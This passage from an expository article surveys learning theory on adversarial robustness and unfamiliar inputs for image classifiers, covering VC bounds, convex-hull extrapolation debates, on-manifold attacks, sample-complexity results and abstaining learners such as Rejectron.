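Adversarial training without outliers did much worse here than in Augustin and colleagues' experiments, probably because these attacks were larger and also disguised known images as unknown. ALOE's result shows that joint training is not sufficient either. RODEO's advantage over ATD was negligible on unfamiliar datasets but large on the four unknown classes, which are closest to the known images. But on CIFAR-100, RODEO's AUROC for attacked unknown classes was only 35.3 per cent, worse than chance.

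The loss in ordinary performance depends on the task. RATIO with the smaller training attack reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 96.2 to 93.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, but from 81.5 to 74.4 per cent on CIFAR-100. RODEO's AUROC for detecting unaltered unknown classes is 79.6 per cent, 17 points below that of the undefended transformer, though the transformer's extensive pretraining accounts for part of the gap. Mirzaei and colleagues accept this loss where attacks are likely. The undefended network would be the better choice for a system that receives only unaltered unknowns.

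## What do these distances imply for theories of generalisation?

Adversarial training protects a network mainly near its training data, and defences that handle both adversarial examples and open-set inputs have to be trained on attacked images from both known and unknown classes. Learning theory gives a reason to expect this, because its main guarantee covers new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, which excludes attacked images and unknown classes.

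### The standard guarantee

Let P be the distribution that produces the training data. A learner receives n independent examples from P and picks a classifier f from some class of possible classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error of f on new inputs from P ≤ error on the training set + a term of order √((d log n + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, where points inside the interval are positive, d is 2. An interval can pick out any subset of two points, but it can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

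The bound provides little information about large networks. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes a 2017 finding by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues that networks can fit completely random labels. If a network can fit any labels on 50,000 images, d is at least 50,000 and the extra term exceeds 1, so the bound places no limit on the error rate.

A held-out test set avoids this problem. For one fixed classifier and m test images, the measured error is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) of the true error on P with probability 1 − δ. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, however large the network is.

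Both versions average over P, so mistakes on inputs that P never produces don't count. If P produces only the cats and lorries in the earlier example, the tilted classifier makes no errors and satisfies the guarantee perfectly, even though a small perturbation can fool it and it labels some unknowns "lorry" with very high confidence.

Ordinary error is the probability that f mislabels x, whereas robust error is the probability that f mislabels some input within ε of x. Robust error can be close to 1 when ordinary error is close to 0, because in many dimensions a rare set of errors can lie near most points. An attacker may not even need to alter an input, since, as Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations*, an attacker who finds a single misclassified input can submit it repeatedly.

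A better fit to the training data also cannot determine how a model behaves outside the range of that data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with a degree-9 polynomial that approximates it. Between −π and π they differ by at most 0.007, so a little noise in the data would hide the difference. At 2π, where the sine is 0, the polynomial is about 11.9.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that a network still gives an answer outside the range of its training data, by extending the outermost pieces of the function it has learned. For example, if a ReLU network has learned x² between −3 and 3 and continues along the tangent at x = 3, it gives 51 at x = 10 instead of 100.

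### Two meanings of interpolation

Nearly all test images lie outside the convex hull of the training set, and researchers disagree about what this implies. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that networks extrapolate all the time, often successfully. They therefore reject hull membership as an indicator of generalisation and call for better geometric definitions of interpolation and extrapolation. Yousefzadeh keeps the hull-based definition and concludes that theories based on interpolation cannot explain how networks generalise. On this view, a theory still has to explain how decision boundaries extend beyond the hull.

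Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "interpolation". In much of learning theory, a model interpolates if it fits every training example exactly, wherever the test points are. This sense appears in work on double descent, in which test error falls as a network grows, rises around the size at which training error first reaches zero, and then falls again. Balestriero et al. and Yousefzadeh and Mollick both distinguish it from the geometric sense, in which a test point lies inside the hull of the training set.

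The standard guarantee doesn't depend on the hull either. A linear classifier in 100 dimensions has a VC dimension of 101, so a million training examples give it a useful bound. If the data fill a 100-dimensional ball, almost every new point will be outside the hull of those examples, but the bound still holds. Test images outside the hull are therefore consistent with the guarantee, though they do rule out the simpler explanation that a network succeeds because each new image is a blend of training images.

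### Does extrapolation require extra parameters?

Yousefzadeh's 2021 paper illustrates the argument with a polynomial curve of degree 7 that separates two sets of points in a plane. Suppose the true boundary follows this curve inside the hull but bends another way outside. Matching it means changing the curve outside the hull while keeping it the same inside, which takes a polynomial of higher degree. With enough spare parameters, infinitely many curves agree inside the hull and differ outside, and the training method determines which one the model learns.

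In *Over-parameterization*, Yousefzadeh (2022) extends this to a general claim that over-parameterisation is necessary for models that extrapolate. A model is over-parameterised if it could lose some parameters and still reach almost zero training loss. The paper is marked as work in progress and states its lemmas without proofs.

The lemma requires the curves to agree inside the hull only within a small tolerance. The claim about polynomials would be right if they had to agree exactly, because two polynomials of degree 7 that agree on a whole interval are identical. With a tolerance, they can be close inside the hull and far apart outside it. Suppose the training data lie between −1 and 1. Adding 0.001x⁷ to a polynomial of degree 7 changes it by at most 0.001 there but by about 2.2 at x = 3, and the degree is still 7. A model can therefore have some freedom to shape the boundary outside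 the hull without extra parameters, although extra parameters give it more.

Extra parameters are also unnecessary when a simple model fits the true boundary. If that boundary is a straight line, a linear classifier can extend it correctly in every direction. At most, the argument shows that over-parameterisation is necessary for full control of the boundary outside the hull, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

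Yousefzadeh's experiments with small ReLU networks fit the weaker claim. Networks with 2, 5 or 10 neurons could not separate the training points. With 30 neurons, about the minimum needed, three training methods gave different boundaries outside the hull. As the networks grew from 50 to 200 neurons, the number of separate boundaries increased both inside and outside the hull. The experiments compared the shapes of the boundaries, so they don't show that larger networks extrapolated more accurately.

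Yousefzadeh and Mollick found that 54 per cent of test points in a credit-risk dataset from the company FICO lay outside the hull, at an average distance of 1.5 per cent of its diameter. In CIFAR-10, all test points lay outside the hull, at an average distance of 10 per cent of its diameter. Deep networks clearly outperform simple models on CIFAR-10 but not on the credit data, as one would expect if their advantage came from extrapolation. However, photographs and credit records differ in many other ways that could also explain this result, and two datasets are too few to tell which explanation is right.

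### Is the hull the right test?

Nearly every test image lies outside the convex hull of the training data, so hull membership cannot explain why a network gets some images right and others wrong. It is more informative for data with few features, where many test points fall inside the hull. Barbiero and colleagues compared three standard models on 109 datasets with 2 to 3,758 features. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine how many members of each class a model finds with how often its labels are right, and have a maximum of 1.

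| Model | Test points inside the hull | Test points outside |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.82 |

All three models performed worse outside the hull, but their performance didn't collapse. Points outside the hull also tend to be further from any training example, so this distance, rather than the hull itself, could explain the gap.

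Bonnasse-Gahot found that distance predicts success better than hull membership does. When a network's features were compressed to 16 numbers, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, which made it possible to separate the effects of the two measures. In a statistical model that used both, distance contributed most of the predictive power, and the effect of hull membership was unreliable across networks and datasets. Distance predicted success less consistently for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, but those networks classified poorly anyway.

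*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) likewise argues that models do best on points that appear to come from the same process as the training data and lie near existing examples in a densely sampled region. It adds that points off the flat subspace containing the training data are even more likely to be out of distribution than points merely outside the hull.

Yousefzadeh and Mollick answer part of this objection by limiting extrapolation to a model's scope, meaning the inputs relevant to its task. A CIFAR-10 classifier's scope includes an unfamiliar photograph of a car but not an X-ray. This matches ordinary expectations, but scope depends on the task rather than the hull. They say some regions inside the hull can be out of scope and some outside it can be in scope. A method for detecting unknown inputs would still need a way to measure scope.

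Whether a model has to extrapolate also depends on the choice of coordinates. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* replaces x with the pair (sin x, cos x). Every x, however large, then falls on the same circle as the training data, which turns extrapolation into interpolation. But this assumes that the true function is periodic. If it is the polynomial instead, the model will be badly wrong at 2π, even though the input now closely resembles the training data.

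*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) proposes coordinates derived from training. Each input has a gradient, which describes how small changes to the network's weights would change its output for that input. Two inputs are similar if the same weight changes affect both. According to the paper, a network extrapolates badly when an input depends on directions that the training gradients don't cover. In one test, a network trained on handwritten digits classified printed ones relatively well for seven of the ten digits and poorly for the rest. Accuracy was higher for inputs more similar to the training gradients. When a network had trained only on the digits 0 to 4, the digits 5 to 9 did not form distinct clusters. The printed set had only ten images per digit, so this evidence for a better measure is preliminary.

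The critics of the hull-based definition have the stronger case. Yousefzadeh's other point still holds, because a good fit inside the hull doesn't determine the boundary outside it.

### Errors on and off the data manifold

The link between generalisation and robustness depends on whether an attack stays on the data manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) introduces FONTS, a dataset whose manifold is known exactly. It contains the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. An on-manifold attack adjusts these transformations within set limits, so the result is always a genuine image of the same letter. An ordinary attack changes each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale of 0 to 1.

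In networks trained on between 250 and 40,000 images, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together as the number of images grew. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, except in adversarially trained networks. Training with on-manifold attacks also lowered test error, especially when there were few training images.

Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, because the data distribution P can produce the attacked images. The experiment supports a close link, but the two are not the same. Gilmer and colleagues found with their sphere network that errors on a high-dimensional manifold can be too rare to appear in a test set, yet an attacker can still find them.

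Stutz and colleagues also found that ordinary attacks left the manifold at nearly a right angle, but almost any random perturbation would do the same, as with the dimpled manifold experiments. Extra data affects the two kinds of attack differently, which is a better reason to treat them separately.

For real images, Stutz and colleagues had to learn the manifold. For each class, they trained a generative model that turns a few numbers into an image, then made attacks by changing those numbers. They kept the models separate to prevent an attack from turning a genuine 5 into a genuine 6. Test error and the success of on-manifold attacks were closely related for handwritten characters but less so for clothing, where the generated images were not close enough to real mistakes. For faces, more training data still improved on-manifold robustness, although most attacked images looked unrealistic.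 The result is therefore clearest on an artificial dataset, and elsewhere depends on the quality of the generator.

A photograph of an unknown class doesn't fit either category. It may lie on the manifold of natural images, but P never produces it, so we have no reason to expect test error to predict how a network will respond to it.

### How much more data robustness can need

On FONTS, adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images as normal training to reach the same accuracy on unperturbed images. Reaching high accuracy under attack can take far more data. Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for two classes with Gaussian noise around opposite means, θ and −θ.

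As an example, suppose inputs have 10,000 coordinates, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 5. A learner multiplies each training example by its label, +1 or −1, and averages the results to get an estimate w of θ. It classifies a new input x by the sign of w·x. If an attacker can change each coordinate by ε, the error rate is

Φ(−(w·θ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂))

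where Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve below t, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in w, and ‖w‖₂ is its Euclidean length. The table gives typical results for ε = 0.5.

| Training examples | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | almost 100% |
| 5 | almost 0 | about 43% |
| 10 | almost 0 | about 0.4% |

With one training example, w is mostly noise. In ordinary use, the noise in w and the noise in a new input largely cancel out. But an attacker who knows w can exploit every coordinate, including the noise. Training on more examples reduces the noise in w by averaging it out.

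The theorem is stronger than the example because it covers every learning method. If σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), where d is now the number of coordinates, one training example can be enough for ordinary accuracy. Training a robust classifier requires a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to ε²√d / log d.

How much extra training data robustness requires depends on the data distribution. In a second model, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, Schmidt and colleagues showed that rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so robustness requires no extra data. Neither model describes photographs, but the Gaussian result is consistent with Prach and Lampert's finding that more training data reliably improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

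### When can a learner recognise unfamiliar inputs?

More examples of known classes may not help with unknown ones. In 2022 Fang and colleagues studied learners that train only on known classes but must also reject unfamiliar inputs. They called the task learnable if, with enough training data, the learner comes close to the best result its class of models can achieve, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

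Learning when to answer "unknown" from examples of known classes alone is impossible if known and unfamiliar inputs can overlap freely. Suppose a blurred picture could show either a cat, which is a known class, or a tiger, which isn't. The best answer is "cat" if tigers are rare when the model is used, and "unknown" if they are common. The training set contains only cats in both cases, so it doesn't show which answer is better.

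Ruling out overlap isn't always enough either. Fang and colleagues proved that the task remains impossible for a class with finite VC dimension if its classifiers can accept infinitely many inputs as known. They also showed that sufficiently large fully connected networks make the task learnable if there is no overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite.

The set of digital images is finite, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images of CIFAR-10 size. A learner that accepted only exact copies of its training images would eventually succeed in theory, but no real training set could come close to containing enough images. Practical detectors therefore depend on further assumptions, such as that unknown inputs will resemble the example outliers used in training.

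### A learner that may abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a guarantee for a learner that receives a batch of unlabelled test inputs and may decline to classify some of them. The guarantee covers arbitrary test inputs, including those designed by an attacker and those from an unfamiliar source.

Learning an interval on a line is a simple example. Suppose the training set has positive examples at 3.2, 5.0 and 6.8 and negative ones at 1.0, 2.9, 7.3 and 9.0. The true interval must start between 2.9 and 3.2 and end between 6.8 and 7.3. The learner rejects inputs in those two gaps and labels every other input correctly. The gaps shrink as data accumulate. With n training examples, they typically contain about 4/n of the inputs from P, or 0.4 per cent for 1,000 examples.

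The case without positive examples is harder. Suppose the training examples are at 1, 2, …, 9 and all are negative. The true interval, if there is one, can't contain a negative example, so it lies either in a single gap between neighbours or beyond one end. The test batch has 100 inputs, with 37 between 4 and 5 and seven in each of the other nine regions. If up to ten errors are allowed, the learner rejects the inputs between 4 and 5 and labels the rest negative. It makes at most seven errors, since the true interval can include inputs from only one region. Without the test batch, the learner could not determine which gap to reject.

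Their general algorithm, Rejectron, applies the same idea to any class of classifiers that contains the true one:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test batch, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop.

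Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, the unrejected inputs that h mislabels make up at most a share ε of the batch. If they made up more, the true classifier would pass the test in step 2, and the algorithm would continue. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it rejects few new inputs from P, by an argument like the one behind the standard guarantee.

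With n training examples, n test inputs and VC dimension d, the errors on the test batch and the rejections of ordinary inputs are each at most

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

with probability 1 − δ. For intervals and δ = 0.05, this is 7.6 per cent when n is 10,000 and 0.9 per cent when n is a million. The attacker can know the classifier, the training data and the algorithm, and can change any number of test inputs by any amount.

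This protection requires more data. When training and test data share a distribution and the class contains a perfect classifier, the standard bound shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. The bound with this protection shrinks only as √(d/n), and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no better rate is possible for some classes. Halving the bound therefore takes about four times as much data instead of twice as much.

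The guarantee limits the average error over a batch, not the error on each input. An error rate of 7.6 per cent allows up to 760 errors among 10,000 test inputs, so an attacker who controls only 100 of them could succeed every time. The guarantee also sets no fixed limit on how many unfamiliar inputs the learner rejects. If the test inputs do not overlap with P, the learner may reject them all.

The strongest assumption is that one function in a known class gives the correct label for every input. In the first interval example, the learner labels an input at 1,000,000 negative rather than rejecting it, which is correct only because the true positives form an interval. A spoon fits the framework if the question is "cat or not?", because "not" is the right answer. If the only labels are "cat" and "lorry", neither is right, and the guarantee doesn't apply. Goldwasser and colleagues also cover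 cases where no classifier in the class is perfect. If the best one has an error rate η on both the training and test distributions, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below the order of √η. For an η of 1 per cent, that limit is 10 per cent, up to a constant factor.

### Rejecting the whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for guarantees that a learner could achieve with a reasonable amount of computation. Their learner also receives unlabelled test inputs, but it accepts or rejects the test distribution as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must have low error on that distribution. It must accept with high probability if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs.

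A two-dimensional example illustrates one of their methods. Suppose the data form a round Gaussian cloud, and the true boundary is a straight line through the centre. Training has fixed the direction of the line to within 1 degree. The label is then uncertain only in wedges around the line, which contain 4/360 of the training distribution, or 1.1 per cent. If 30 per cent of the test inputs fall in the wedges, the learner rejects the test set. A minimal attack that pushes inputs just across the learned line, but not across the true one, would put them in the wedges.

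The tiger from the earlier toy example, at (20, 5), is about 31 degrees from the boundary between cats and lorries. A whole test set of such tigers would pass the wedge test, and the learner would classify them all as cats. The proof assumes that every input belongs on one side of the true line, so it doesn't allow for a third class.

A second method compares the moments of the two sets of inputs, such as their means, variances and correlations, and rejects the test set if any differ too much. This works for classifiers such as decision trees and intersections of several linear classifiers when the training inputs have a suitable known distribution. But checking for a shift can take much longer than learning. For convex sets in d dimensions with Gaussian data, known methods of ordinary learning take time that grows roughly as 2 to the power √d, while Klivans and colleagues proved that any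 learner with their guarantee needs time that grows as 2 to a power proportional to d.

Their original algorithms could reject a test set because of a small, harmless shift. In 2024, Goel and colleagues gave versions that tolerate moderate shifts, and efficient algorithms that reject individual inputs, for several of the same classes.

### What reaches deep networks

The held-out estimate applies to any deep network, but only for inputs from P. Certified defences prove that no small change to an individual image will alter its label, but they don't show how the network will treat a photograph of something new.

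In principle, the guarantee for learners that may abstain covers deep networks, because a ReLU network with a fixed number of weights has a finite VC dimension, d. The amount of data required is an obstacle, however. Even if d were only 50,000, limiting errors and rejections to 10 per cent each would take about 290 million training examples and as many test inputs. Rejectron also needs to find the network that disagrees most with the first one on the test batch while still fitting the training data. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find that network, and a failed search could make the algorithm stop too early.

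The idea can still be useful without the proof. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on lower-case handwritten letters and added capitals to the test set. In another test, they imitated an attacker who repeats inputs that the classifier gets wrong. One variant of the method needs no training labels, and its simplest version kept accuracy high. Most of the inputs it rejected were capitals or the attacker's repeats.

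In 2025 Chandrasekaran and colleagues advanced the testable approach with the first efficient algorithms that make no assumptions about the test inputs and either learn a neural network with low error on the test distribution or detect a shift. Their fastest algorithm covers networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which have a smooth S-shaped response, and needs certain conditions on the training distribution. The guarantee applies only to networks trained with their algorithms, so it doesn't cover an image classifier trained in the usual way.
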